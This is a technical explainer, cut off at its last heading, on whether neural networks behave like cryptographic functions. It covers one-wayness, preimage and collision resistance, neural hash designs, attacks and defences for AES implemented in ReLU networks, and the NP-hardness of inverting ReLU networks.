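# Security properties of neural networks treated as functions: one-wayness, preimage resistance and differential behaviour

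## What it means to ask cryptographic questions of a neural network

A trained neural network is a fixed function that turns input numbers into output numbers through a set sequence of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. Cryptographers ask whether an attacker can work back from a function's output to an input that produces it, find two inputs with the same output, or predict the effect of a small change to the input. People who design hash functions, which turn a message of any length into a short fingerprint, want the answer to all three questions to be no.

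Hardly anyone designs a neural network to have cryptographic properties. But the questions matter in practice, because some companies use networks to compute fingerprints of images, and engineers often store a network's outputs in place of private text or pictures. The answers depend heavily on where the network's weights came from.

### Networks as functions

The smallest network is a single neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function φ to the total:

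c = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ + b)

A common choice for φ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is max(0, z). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, if a ReLU neuron has weights (2, −1, 3) and bias 1, the input (1, 4, 2) gives a total of 2 − 4 + 6 + 1 = 5. The total is positive, so the neuron outputs 5.

A layer is a row of neurons that all receive the same inputs. With weight matrix W and bias vector b, it computes max(0, Wx + b), and a deep network feeds each layer's output into the next. Each ReLU is on if its weighted sum plus bias is positive and off otherwise. As long as no unit switches, the network is a linear function plus a constant. The input space therefore splits into polyhedral pieces called linear regions, each with its own function of this kind. For example, |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) has two regions, and the output 3 has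 one preimage in each, 3 and −3.

A ReLU network with N units has at most 2^N on/off patterns. An attacker who knew the right pattern for a target output could quickly find a matching real-valued input by linear programming. Any difficulty in inverting the network on real inputs therefore comes from finding the pattern.

Language models need one more step, because text is not a list of numbers. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the network looks up a vector of numbers for each token. The set of possible inputs is finite but very large. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 already allow about 10^47 different sequences.

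### The definitions

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert on a typical input. More exactly, pick an n-bit x at random, compute f(x), and give the result to an algorithm A. The function is one-way if, for every efficient A and every constant c,

Pr[ f(A(f(x))) = f(x) ] < 1/n^c

once n is large enough. Cryptographers call a probability that shrinks this fast negligible. Note that A does not have to return x. Any preimage counts.

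Informal descriptions of hash-function properties had left much room for confusion. *Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics* (Rogaway and Shrimpton, 2004) cleared up much of it by defining each property as a game. In the paper, a hash function H takes a key K and an m-bit message M and returns n bits. The key is public and only selects one function from a family.

| Property | The attacker receives | The attacker wins by returning |
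|---|---|---|
| Preimage resistance | K and Y = H(K, M), for a random M | any M′ with H(K, M′) = Y |
| Second-preimage resistance | K and a random M | M′ ≠ M with H(K, M′) = H(K, M) |
| Collision resistance | K alone | M ≠ M′ with H(K, M) = H(K, M′) |

A family has the property if every attacker with a realistic amount of computing time has at most a tiny probability of winning, taken over the random choice of K and M.

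Some attacks work on any function. Finding a preimage or second preimage of an n-bit output by blind trial takes about 2^(n−1) evaluations, but finding a collision takes only about 1.2 · 2^(n/2), because every pair of trials is another chance of a match (Mironov, 2005, *Hash functions*). A function with few possible outputs therefore can't resist these attacks. If an image classifier has 1,000 labels that come up equally often, some 38 random images give a better than even chance of a collision, and 1,001 images guarantee one.

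Collision resistance implies second-preimage resistance, because anyone who can find a partner for a random message can choose a message, find its partner, and have a collision. Getting from there to preimage resistance takes more care. Suppose an attacker has a program that finds preimages and wants a second preimage of M. The attacker hashes M, runs the program on the hash, and hopes that it returns something other than M. At most 2^n of the 2^m messages have no partner. For the rest, nothing in the hash distinguishes M from its partners, so at least half of the program's successes are second preimages. Rogaway and Shrimpton turn this into a bound on the two winning probabilities:

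Pr[preimage] ≤ 2 · Pr[second preimage] + 2^(n−m)

If the function maps 256 bits to 128, the last term of the bound is 2^(−128), which is small enough that collision resistance implies preimage resistance. If the input and output have the same length, the last term is 1 and the bound is trivial. The identity function, for example, has no collisions, but anyone can invert it by copying the output. So proving that a transformer (the usual design for language models) never maps two prompts to the same internal state would not by itself show that the prompt is hard to recover.

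Preimage resistance also does not imply second-preimage resistance. If a preimage-resistant function is modified to ignore the last bit of its input, finding preimages remains hard, but flipping that bit always gives a second preimage.

A pseudorandom function is a keyed family F whose key k stays secret. A tester D may query a box that contains either F(k, ·) or a truly random function R, and has to say which. The family is pseudorandom if, for every efficient D,

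| Pr[D accepts F(k, ·)] − Pr[D accepts R] |

is negligible. One-way functions are both sufficient and necessary for building these, as Hirahara and Nanashima (2026), in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, recall. Collision resistance seems to need more. Mironov cites a result by Daniel Simon as strong evidence that one-way functions alone cannot supply it.

The remaining two definitions concern small changes. Write x ⊕ eᵢ for x with its i-th bit flipped. A function has the avalanche property if, for every input bit i and output bit j,

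Pr[ fⱼ(x ⊕ eᵢ) ≠ fⱼ(x) ] ≈ 1/2

over random x. In practice engineers measure it. The designers of a fast hash called HighwayHash, in *Fast keyed hash/pseudo-random function using SIMD multiply and permute* (2016), counted their test as a success if each output bit's flip rate came within 1% of one half. A pseudorandom function has to pass such a test, since otherwise a tester could flip bits, count, and tell it from a random function.

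A differential is an input difference Δ together with an output difference ∇, and its probability is

Pr[ f(x ⊕ Δ) ⊕ f(x) = ∇ ]

For a random function with n output bits, this probability is around 2^(−n) for any nonzero Δ, and an attacker looks for a pair of input and output differences where it is much larger. For real-valued networks, addition and subtraction replace ⊕. The example neuron has a perfect differential, because adding (1, 2, 0) to any input changes the total by 2 − 2 = 0 and leaves the output unchanged. Adding it to (1, 4, 2) gives (2, 6, 2), a second preimage of 5. Any ReLU network behaves similarly within a linear region, where the output difference is a fixed matrix times the input difference.

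### The claim that a neuron is one-way

In the 2000s researchers proposed several hash functions built from neural networks, and the argument for them began with the single neuron. Lian (2007), in *Image Authentication Based on Neural Networks*, observed that a network often has more inputs than outputs. Lian wrote that computing the output c from the inputs is easy but recovering the inputs from c is as difficult as having to "solve a singular equation", and concluded that the process is one-way. Lian, Sun and Wang (2007), in *One-way Hash Function Based on Neural Network*, built a complete hash design from the same observation.

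An attacker who sees the output 5 from a ReLU neuron with weights (2, −1, 3) and bias 1 can find an input that produces it. Setting the second and third inputs to zero leaves 2x₁ + 1 = 5, which gives the input (2, 0, 0). The same method gives ((y − 1)/2, 0, 0) for any positive target y, and (−1, 0, 0) works for a target of zero. The equation for the output 5 is singular, meaning that it has no unique solution. Its solutions form the plane 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ = 4, and having so many makes it easier to find one.

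The argument does show that nobody can tell from the output that the original input was (1, 4, 2), however much computing they do, because every point on the plane fits equally well. This is a real limit on the attacker, and it may matter to a person whose private data went in. But a system that checks a message by its hash, which is what hash functions are for, will accept (2, 0, 0) just as readily, so the layer is many-to-one without being one-way. Adding neurons does not fix this as long as there are fewer neurons than inputs, because the attacker then has several linear equations in a larger number of unknowns and can solve them by ordinary elimination.

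The full design of Lian and colleagues combined linear equations with a chaotic map. Its three layers compressed 32 numbers of 32 bits each (1,024 bits in all) into 128 bits. The map, used as the activation function, is a zigzag of four straight pieces on the interval from 0 to 1, and applying it repeatedly amplifies small differences. The first and last layers applied it at least 50 times. The designers accepted that an attacker who could see the totals going into the map would need only 32 chosen examples to undo the first linear step, so the security depended on the map. They argued that undoing T iterations takes 4^T work, which is at least 2^100 for 50 or more iterations.

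That figure has the same flaw as the argument about the neuron. Each of the four pieces covers the whole interval, so every value has about four preimages after one iteration and about 4^T after T iterations. An attacker who knows the map's control parameter Q can find one of them by inverting the first piece at each iteration, which takes T multiplications by Q. Rounding would complicate a real attack, and Lian and colleagues also meant the key to be secret, which changes the problem, but 4^T still does not measure the attacker's work.

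Their other evidence was experimental. They flipped single bits of a test message and of the key, and each time close to half of the 128 output bits changed. This shows only the avalanche property, which a good block cipher, the standard tool for encrypting data in fixed-size chunks, also has. But a block cipher is not one-way when the attacker may choose the key because, as Mironov points out, the attacker can fix any key and decrypt. The collision argument was even weaker, since it relied on the 2^64 operations that a generic search needs for a 128-bit output, and a generic attack only sets an upper limit on a function's security.

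*Cryptanalysis and improvement on a parallel keyed hash function* describes two kinds of forgery and a weak-key attack against a later design in this family, a hash based on a chaotic neural network.

### Fitting the definitions to a network

Applying the games above to an actual network takes some decisions first, and the answer can change with them.

Collision resistance is the most awkward of these properties to define for a single trained network. Any function that compresses its inputs has collisions. In Bellare and Rogaway's example, 2^256 messages map to 2^160 hash values, so some messages must share a value. For any fixed compressing function, there is always a fast program that outputs a collision because the colliding pair is already written into it. Perhaps nobody knows that program, but it exists, so the statement "no efficient algorithm finds a collision" is false for every such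 function. The formal definition avoids this problem by using a random key, which a single trained network doesn't have. Preimage and second-preimage resistance can still be defined without a random key because the challenge is random. Rogaway and Shrimpton define versions of both with the key held fixed to cover the standard hash function SHA-1, and a single trained network is in the same position.

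A single network also has a fixed size, so "negligible for large n" has no meaning for it. The definition needs a specific limit on computation instead. Mironov calls a problem infeasible if no program that runs for fewer than T steps solves it with probability above T/2^80.

The data can also serve as the key, with the network's weights as the input. In *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?*, Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2025) do this for a one-layer network. Their key is a random matrix of data points, and a collision is two different sets of weights that give every data point the same label.

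How hard a neuron is to invert also depends on which inputs are allowed. If the neuron above accepts only zeros and ones, (2, 0, 0) is no longer allowed, and of the eight possible inputs only (1, 1, 1) gives 5. With three inputs, we can find this by trying them all. With 300 inputs and weights hundreds of digits long, inverting the neuron becomes the subset-sum problem (find the numbers in a list that add up to a given total), which no known algorithm solves efficiently in every case. So a single neuron can be hard to invert, but because its inputs are discrete and its weights are large, not because it has more inputs than outputs.

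The distribution of inputs also matters. An image whose pixels are chosen at random looks like static. An attacker who finds static that a network maps to the same output as a private photograph has found a preimage but learned little about the photograph.

Real-valued outputs seldom agree to the last digit, so a natural relaxation is to accept near-collisions, which are pairs of inputs whose outputs differ by at most some ε. Near-collisions are easy to find in any continuous function, because a small enough change to an input keeps the output within ε. Raising the first input of the neuron by 0.001, for example, changes the output by 0.002. The definition is useful only if it also requires the two inputs to be far apart, or to differ in some way that people care about.

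Finally, the attacker may know the weights or may only be able to send queries and read the answers. Security games for hash functions, which are public, assume that the attacker knows the whole function, while those for pseudorandom functions assume a hidden key. A network behind a commercial interface is closer to the second case as long as its weights stay secret. Resistance to an attacker who can only query the network is a weaker claim than resistance to one who knows the weights.

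### Worst case and average case

Many hardness theorems about networks show that some task is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, P is the class of problems that are quick to solve, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP. If P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, but one might still solve nearly all of them. For example, subset sum is NP-hard, but if the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the solution is the target written in binary. Worst-case hardness means only that hard instances exist, whereas cryptography needs average-case hardness, which means that almost all instances drawn at random by a procedure anyone can run are hard.

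Nobody has proved even the weaker statement, that P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow does not expect to live to see a proof, and adds that P ≠ NP could hold while solvers and neural networks do fine on the problems people care about (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). His colleague Aaronson thinks a proof is not far off, after a run of AI-written proofs in the field (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026).

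A proof that P ≠ NP would not show that one-way functions exist. If one-way functions exist, then some problems in NP are hard on average, which in turn implies P ≠ NP, but nobody knows how to prove the converse of either implication. Complexity theorists use the name Pessiland for a world in which NP is hard on average but one-way functions do not exist. Hirahara and Nanashima have narrowed down what Pessiland would look like by studying the task of estimating the length of the shortest program that fits a set of random labelled examples. A parameter ℓ measures how much outside advice it takes to generate the examples. NP is hard on average exactly when estimating that length to within a factor slightly below ℓ is hard on average. One-way functions exist exactly when the task remains hard for a factor of a large constant times ℓ. In Pessiland, the task would therefore be hard at the first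 factor but not at the second.

Any claim that a particular function is one-way, whether or not it is a neural network, rests on a hardness assumption that can turn out to be false. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a worst-case assumption that hundreds of studies rely on. P ≠ NP and the existence of one-way functions are separate conjectures and remain open.

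How much we can say about a network's security depends on how its weights were set. In a constructed network, someone chose them by hand. On inputs of zeros and ones, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes "and" and 1 − x computes "not", which is enough to build any digital circuit, so theorems about circuits also apply to these networks. A random network has weights drawn from a stated distribution. The drawn weights can serve as the key and the width as the security parameter n, and average-case questions make sense without adjustment.

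Networks trained by gradient descent on data are the ones people use, and they fit the definitions worst. One could try to treat the random seed of the training run as a key, but testing a claim about the average over seeds would then require many retrained copies, and even a second copy of a large language model is very expensive to train.

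## Networks built to compute one-way functions

If one-way functions exist, some neural networks compute them. Replacing each gate in a digital circuit for the function with one or two ReLU units produces such a network. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) gives the following gates for inputs y₁, y₂, … that are each 0 or 1.

| Gate | Network | Check on 0/1 inputs |
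|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(Σ(yᵢ − 1) + 1) | All ones give 1. Each zero lowers the total by 1, so any zero gives 0. |
| OR | ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − Σyᵢ)) | All zeros make the inner unit 1 and the output 0. Any one makes the inner unit 0 and the output 1. |
| NOT | ReLU(1 − y) | 0 gives 1, and 1 gives 0. |

Each gate outputs exactly 0 or 1, so no error builds up when gates are chained. Gupta and colleagues write bits as +1 and −1, which requires only an extra layer at each end to convert between the two encodings. They conclude that a ReLU network with polynomially many parameters and weights of constant size can simulate any polynomial-size circuit. Every one-way function is efficiently computable by definition, so it has polynomial-size circuits and such networks can compute it.

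On bit strings, the network computes the same function as the circuit, so anyone who can invert one can invert the other. Seeing the weights doesn't help an attacker, because they only describe a circuit that was already public. The network is also hard to invert on a random input, whereas an NP-hardness proof would only show that it is hard to invert in the worst case.

A network that computes a one-way function need not be deep either. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2004 result by Applebaum, Ishai and Kushilevitz that many candidate one-way functions have constant-depth circuits. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) mentions Naor and Reingold's construction of pseudorandom functions, which fits in constant-depth circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of bits reaches a set level. Two ReLUs can make one, because for integer z,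 ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) is 0 when z ≤ 0 and 1 when z ≥ 1.

So the ReLU architecture does not rule out one-wayness. We can infer little about trained networks from this, because someone put the circuit into these weights by hand, and there is no evident reason why gradient descent would find anything like it.

### A one-way function inside a diffusion model

Gupta and colleagues needed these gates for a theorem about diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it in steps. At each step, a network estimates the score, the gradient of the log-density of the data after a given amount of noise is added. With accurate scores, generating a sample takes polynomial time.

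People often want to solve a harder problem, such as filling in the missing part of a photograph or reconstructing an MRI scan. They have a measurement y = Ax + η, where A is a known matrix with fewer rows than columns and η is Gaussian noise, and they want to sample x from its distribution given y, which is called posterior sampling.

The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist. Then, for any number of measurements m between d^0.01 and d/2, there is a distribution over d-dimensional vectors for which a polynomial-size network computes accurate scores, but no polynomial-time algorithm can sample from the posterior, even roughly. A sampler is roughly correct if, for 90% of measurements, its output can be matched to a true posterior sample so that the two lie within distance 1/10 of each other at least 90% of the time.

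A natural first attempt at a proof draws a random bit string s and outputs the pair (s, f(s)), where f is a one-way function. These pairs are easy to generate, and if the measurement reveals f(s), sampling s requires finding a preimage. However, a diffusion model needs scores at every noise level. At moderate noise, many different pairs could have produced the same noisy point, and the score averages over all of them. That average might be hard to compute, in which case the small score network claimed in the theorem might not exist.

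Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem by encoding f(s) at a finer scale than s. Each bit of s becomes a number near +R or −R, with R fairly large. Each bit of f(s) becomes a draw from a bell curve restricted to a grid of spacing ε, which is shifted by ε/2 or not depending on the bit. The score is easy to compute under both heavy and light noise. Heavy noise blurs both grids into the same bell curve, so the score doesn't depend on f. Under light noise, the network can read s from the signs of the first coordinates, compute f(s) with the gates above, and determine which grids apply.

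Suppose someone has a fast posterior sampler and wants a preimage of z. They encode z on the grids, add a little noise, give the result to the sampler as a measurement, and round the first coordinates of its output to +1 or −1. This takes barely longer than running the sampler and yields a preimage with probability at least 1/4. A fast algorithm can invert a one-way function with only negligible probability, so the fast sampler cannot exist.

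If some one-way function takes exponential time to invert, posterior sampling takes time exponential in m on such a distribution. The crude method of generating samples until one fits the measurement is then close to optimal in general. The distribution is very artificial, however. Gupta and colleagues point out that people run approximate posterior samplers every day and seem to get decent results, so a theory of why they work has to assume something about the data. The theorem rules out a method that is fast on every distribution, but photographs may well be easier to sample than this distribution.

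### Inputs between zero and one

So far the one-way function's inputs have all been bits, but a ReLU unit accepts any real number. For example, AND(0.5, 1) is ReLU(−0.5 + 0 + 1) = 0.5, a value that no Boolean circuit produces.

It gets worse when a real input produces an output that looks legitimate. The formula "y and not y" is false for both values of a bit. At y = 2, however, the NOT gate returns ReLU(−1) = 0 and the AND gate returns ReLU(2 + 0 − 1) = 1. Forcing inputs into the range from 0 to 1 does not fix this in general. Consider

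(y₁ or y₂) and (y₁ or not y₂) and (not y₁ or y₂) and (not y₁ or not y₂)

No pair of bits satisfies all four brackets, but setting both inputs to 0.5 does. Each NOT then returns 0.5, each OR returns 1, and the AND of four ones is 1. So a network can be hard to invert if the attacker has to return bits, but easy if real numbers are allowed.

Shamir's slides for a talk titled *Deep Neural Cryptography* show how large the gap can be, using a network that outputs 1 for the correct n-bit password and 0 for all others. A single ReLU can do this. For the password 101 it is ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1), which Shamir calls a corner function because it picks out one corner of a cube. An attacker who can send only bits needs on the order of 2^n guesses, since each 0 reveals almost nothing, but one who can send real numbers needs only n. This attacker starts from the centre of the cube, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and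 raises one coordinate at a time by n, which is 3 here. A positive output means that the bit is 1, and an output of 0 means that it is 0. The network gives 2.5 for (3.5, 0.5, 0.5), 0 for (0.5, 3.5, 0.5) and 2.5 for (0.5, 0.5, 3.5), so the password is 101.

### Breaking a network that computes AES

The same problem affects real ciphers. *Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026) studies it for AES, the standard block cipher. A first version appeared in 2025 as *How to Securely Implement Cryptography in Deep Neural Networks*. A network that computes AES could be used to decrypt an input inside a model or to check that a prompt comes from an authorised user.

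The secret key is stored in weights that the attacker can't see, but the attacker can send the network any real-valued inputs and read the output. An implementation is correct if it returns the right bits whenever the input consists of bits. It is secure if real-valued queries reveal nothing about the key that binary queries to the cipher would not reveal.

AES-128 encrypts 128 bits at a time with a 128-bit key. It needs only two kinds of operation: exclusive or (XOR), which returns 1 when two bits differ, and fixed tables that map 8 bits to 8 bits. The most important table is the S-box. Each of its output bits is 1 for exactly 128 of the 256 possible inputs, so a sum of 128 corner functions computes it, and one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons computes all eight. XOR takes two neurons:

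XOR(x, k) = ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(k − x) = |x − k|

Gerault and colleagues call the result the natural implementation. It is correct, but they broke it with a query count that grows only linearly with the key length.

AES begins by XORing each input bit x with a key bit k. The attacker sets x to a small positive value ε, then to −ε, and keeps the other inputs fixed. If k = 0, the XOR gives ε both times, so the rest of the network receives identical numbers and the two outputs match. If k = 1, the XOR gives 1 − ε and then 1 + ε, and the outputs usually differ. The attacker can therefore recover each key bit separately. In differential terms, when the key bit is 0, an input difference of 2ε always produces an output difference of zero.

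Clipping every input to the range from 0 to 1 defends against the use of −ε, but the attacker can then use the S-box. Suppose each corner function is steep enough to reach zero before the neighbouring corner. A tiny change in the input then changes an S-box output bit if the bit is 1 and leaves it unchanged if the bit is 0. All eight output bits stay unchanged only when the S-box returns 00000000, which happens only for the input 01010010. The attacker tries values for one byte of the plaintext, changing each slightly, until the change no longer affects the final output. If this happens at 11110000, the key byte is 11110000 XOR 01010010, or 10100010.

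The attack recovered the key of full AES-128 every time. In sample runs published with the code for *Deep Neural Cryptography*, it took 512 pairs of queries on the natural network and 4,096 pairs (256 for each of the 16 key bytes) on the clipped one. A brute-force search would take up to 2^128 attempts. Switching to another activation function does little to prevent the attack, since Shamir describes a version for smooth sigmoid units.

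Like block ciphers, ReLU networks alternate linear layers with one kind of nonlinear component. However, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) points out that in a block cipher even a one-bit difference significantly alters the nonlinear behaviour. Two different inputs to a block cipher must differ by at least one bit, whereas the real-valued inputs to a ReLU network can differ by arbitrarily small amounts.

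It is less clear how well the attack works on versions of AES with longer keys. AES mixes in a new round key at each stage, and the first round key is the whole secret key in AES-128 but only half of it in AES-256. *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations* (Kim, 2026) reports recovering the full key of AES-128, AES-192 and AES-256 in tests on 1,000 random keys, with on the order of 128 queries per round. Five months later, *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography* (Kim and Lee, 2026) stated that known attacks on the unprotected network recover only the first round key, and reported needing about 2^39 queries to recover the second round key of AES-256. The most likely explanation is that the attacker in the earlier paper has more access to the network, such as being able to query individual rounds.

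### Repairing the network

The ideal defence would round every input to 0 or 1 before it reaches the cipher. No ReLU network can do this, because its output changes continuously and has to pass through the values in between. Gerault and colleagues instead make the network output zero wherever rounding is ambiguous, which hides the transition.

The repair needs two small functions, shown here with cut-offs at 1/3 and 2/3:

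STEP(x) = 3 · [ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)]

RECT(x) = 3 · [ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3) + ReLU(x − 1)]

STEP is 0 below 1/3 and 1 above 2/3. RECT is 1 between those points, falls to 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, and stays 0 beyond them. The network applies STEP to each input, runs the cipher, and clips the outputs to the range from 0 to 1. It also sums RECT over all inputs to get MASK. The network then computes ReLU(output − MASK) for each output bit. If any input lies between 1/3 and 2/3, MASK is at least 1, so every output is 0. If all inputs are bits, MASK is 0 and the cipher's output is unchanged.

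For an input such as (0.1, 1), STEP produces (0, 1) and MASK is 0.3, so an output bit of 1 becomes 0.7 and an output bit of 0 stays 0. The attacker could get this result by requesting the encryption of (0, 1) and subtracting 0.3 from each 1. The same holds for every input outside the ambiguous zone, so real-valued queries reveal nothing extra about the key.

The repair works for any cryptographic function. It adds a constant number of layers and a number of neurons proportional to the number of inputs and outputs. In the published benchmarks, it slowed encryption by 2.8% for a single block and by 0.3% for a batch of 10,000.

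A one-way function has no secret key to protect, so it needs a different guarantee. Shamir's guarantee for networks that verify digital signatures is that anyone who finds a real-valued signature the repaired network accepts can also find a binary one the original scheme accepts. Much the same argument works for preimages if the one-way function is given an extra output bit that is always 1 before its network is repaired. A real-valued input can then match a target only if the extra bit is 1, which requires MASK to be 0. In that case every coordinate is at most 0 or at least 1, and rounding gives a binary preimage. With exact arithmetic, the repaired network is therefore one-way even if the attacker can use real-valued inputs.

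The repaired network is not second-preimage resistant over the real numbers, though. Replacing any 0 in the input with −5 leaves the output unchanged, which gives a second preimage without any search. A hash function built this way would need a separate check that its inputs are bits, or a rule that inputs which round to the same bits count as the same message.

The proof also assumes exact real numbers, which computers do not have. When *Implementing Cryptography in AI Systems* (Schneier, 2025) publicised the first version of the work, a commenter, Clive Robinson, objected that current networks run on digital hardware and only imitate real numbers. Kim and Lee showed that this difference matters by finding input values that the repaired network fails to round to a bit and using them to recover the first round key of protected AES-128 in 128 queries. Such values exist in all four number formats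 they tested, from 16 to 64 bits, so higher precision does not remove the problem.

The STEP formula above shows how rounding errors can cause this. Near 300, a standard 16-bit format can store only multiples of 0.25. It rounds 300 − 1/3 to 299.75 and 300 − 2/3 to 299.25, so STEP(300) comes out as 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 instead of 1. An XOR with the key bit then gives 1.5 or 0.5, neither of which is a bit. Kim and Lee block their attack by clamping inputs to the range from 0 to 1 before the rounding step. It remains an open question whether the whole construction can be proved secure in finite precision.

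Another option is to avoid ReLU gates. Jin, Ma and Lin (2025), in *Repurposing Neural Networks for Efficient Cryptographic Computation*, translated AES and two other ciphers into models for TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, using layers that look up table entries and XOR whole bytes. Their AES ran up to 4.09 times as fast as earlier versions for graphics processors. The jitter attack doesn't work on a lookup table because the table has no entries for fractional inputs such as 0.5. But these layers have no useful gradient for gradient descent, which makes them very unlike the layers of a trained network.

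## The worst-case difficulty of inverting a ReLU network

A network that computes a one-way function is hard to invert because someone chose its weights for that purpose. Complexity theorists have studied a more general problem, in which an algorithm receives the weights of an arbitrary ReLU network G and an output x, and must find an input z with G(z) = x or report that none exists. Much of this work concerns image generators, which turn a short list of numbers into a picture. Finding the numbers behind a given picture helps engineers remove noise from it or fill in missing parts.

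### From one layer to two

A single layer is easy to invert because its output shows which units are on. Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019), in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, wrote the problem as a linear program, with one condition for each output xᵢ:

wᵢ·z + bᵢ = xᵢ if xᵢ > 0

wᵢ·z + bᵢ ≤ 0 if xᵢ = 0

Standard solvers take polynomial time to find a z that meets all the conditions. For example, if a layer has the units ReLU(z₁ + 2z₂) and ReLU(3z₁ + z₂), and their outputs are 1 and 0, then z must satisfy z₁ + 2z₂ = 1 and 3z₁ + z₂ ≤ 0. One solution is (−1, 1).

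If another layer subtracts the second unit's output from the first's and applies a ReLU, an attacker who sees a final output of 1 no longer knows the hidden values, which could be (1, 0), (7, 6) or any other pair in which the first value is larger by 1. Lei and colleagues point out that the inputs (−1, 1) and (1, 3) both produce 1, but the point halfway between them, (0, 2), produces 2. If two points satisfy a linear program's constraints, so does every point between them, so no single linear program describes this network's preimages. An algorithm can still try every on/off pattern, but this may take exponential time.

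Lei and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given output has a preimage is NP-complete (NP-hard and in NP) for two-layer ReLU networks whose inputs are +1 or −1, and for four-layer networks with real inputs. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide this for every such network. The real-input problem is in NP because, given the right on/off pattern of the ReLUs, a linear program can check that a preimage exists.

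### Solving a formula by inverting a network

The hardness proofs start from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses joined by "and". Each clause joins up to three literals by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some choice of zeros and ones makes every clause true. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a compact way to turn such a formula into a ReLU network with real inputs. Consider

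(y₁ or y₂) and (not y₁ or y₂) and (not y₁ or not y₂)

Only y₁ = 0, y₂ = 1 makes all three clauses true. (Formulas with two literals per clause are always easy to solve, but the construction is the same for three.)

With the simple AND, OR and NOT gates, an attacker could cheat by setting both inputs to 0.5. Wurm's network prevents this by using two functions that are both zero at 0.5:

TRUE(z) = 2 · ReLU(z − 1/2) − 2 · ReLU(z − 1)

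FALSE(z) = 2 · ReLU(1/2 − z) − 2 · ReLU(−z)

TRUE is 0 up to z = 1/2, rises to 1 at z = 1 and stays there. FALSE is its mirror image. The next layer adds up the literals in each clause and caps the sum s at 1 by computing ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1). The output unit adds up the clause values. A formula with n variables and m clauses needs 4n + 2m + 1 units, which is 15 here.

| Input | y₁ or y₂ | not y₁ or y₂ | not y₁ or not y₂ | Output |
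|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.9) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

When the inputs are bits, the network outputs the number of true clauses. To solve the formula, we use an inversion algorithm to find an input with output 3, then round each coordinate to 0 or 1. For example, the algorithm might return (−4, 7), which rounds to (0, 1).

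The rounded input always satisfies the formula. If it made a clause false, every literal in that clause would be 0 at the unrounded input, so the clause would add nothing to the output. The other two clauses add at most 1 each, so the output could not be 3.

Building the network takes time proportional to the length of the formula, so a polynomial-time inversion algorithm would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. This is true even if the algorithm works only when a preimage exists, because we can stop it at its time limit and check its answer. If the answer is wrong or missing, the formula has no solution.

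### Approximate inversion and running times

An attacker can often make do with an input whose output is merely close to the target. Li, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *MixCon*, proved that this can be hard too. Their networks h have two layers, inputs between −1 and 1, and no ReLU on the output. For a target z with m₂ coordinates, an ε-approximate preimage is an input x with

‖h(x) − z‖ ≤ ε√m₂

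which means a typical error of at most ε per output. For some constant ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm finds one whenever an exact preimage exists, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm.

The proof uses the fact that it is hard to find an assignment that satisfies noticeably more than 7/8 of a formula's clauses, even when the formula has a solution. (A random assignment satisfies 7/8 of them on average if each clause has three literals.) The network has one output per clause, which is 1 if the clause is false and has a target of 0. It also has many copies of |xᵢ| with a target of 1, which penalise any xᵢ other than +1 or −1. Rounding an approximate preimage therefore gives an assignment that satisfies noticeably more than 7/8 of the clauses, so approximate preimages are also hard to find.

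However, the constant ε is below two billionths. Li and colleagues set ε = 1/(60B), where B is the largest number of clauses in which a variable may appear, and they take B to be at least ten million in their proof. The theorem therefore does not exclude an algorithm that gets every output right to six decimal places, which would be accurate enough for most attacks.

*On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (Duman Keles and Hegde, 2023) gives lower bounds on the running time of inversion under two assumptions. The exponential time hypothesis states that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(δn) time for some δ > 0. A stronger version states that, for formulas with longer clauses, no algorithm does substantially better than trying all 2^n assignments. Under the stronger version, exact inversion of a four-layer network with n real inputs takes about 2^n steps, as does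 approximate inversion under some measures of distance. For approximate inversion under Euclidean distance, the paper derives a weaker exponential bound from the original hypothesis.

AFP reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have since each announced that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. The stronger version implies the original, so a disproof of the original refutes both and leaves these lower bounds without support. It also removes the support for an exponential bound that Li and colleagues derived from the original hypothesis. The reductions are still valid, and because they start from NP-hard problems, they still show that approximate inversion is NP-hard. Inversion may also still take exponential time, because using a faster 3-SAT algorithm on a network requires translating the network into a formula, which may have far more variables than the network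 has inputs.

### Whether all the preimages lie close together

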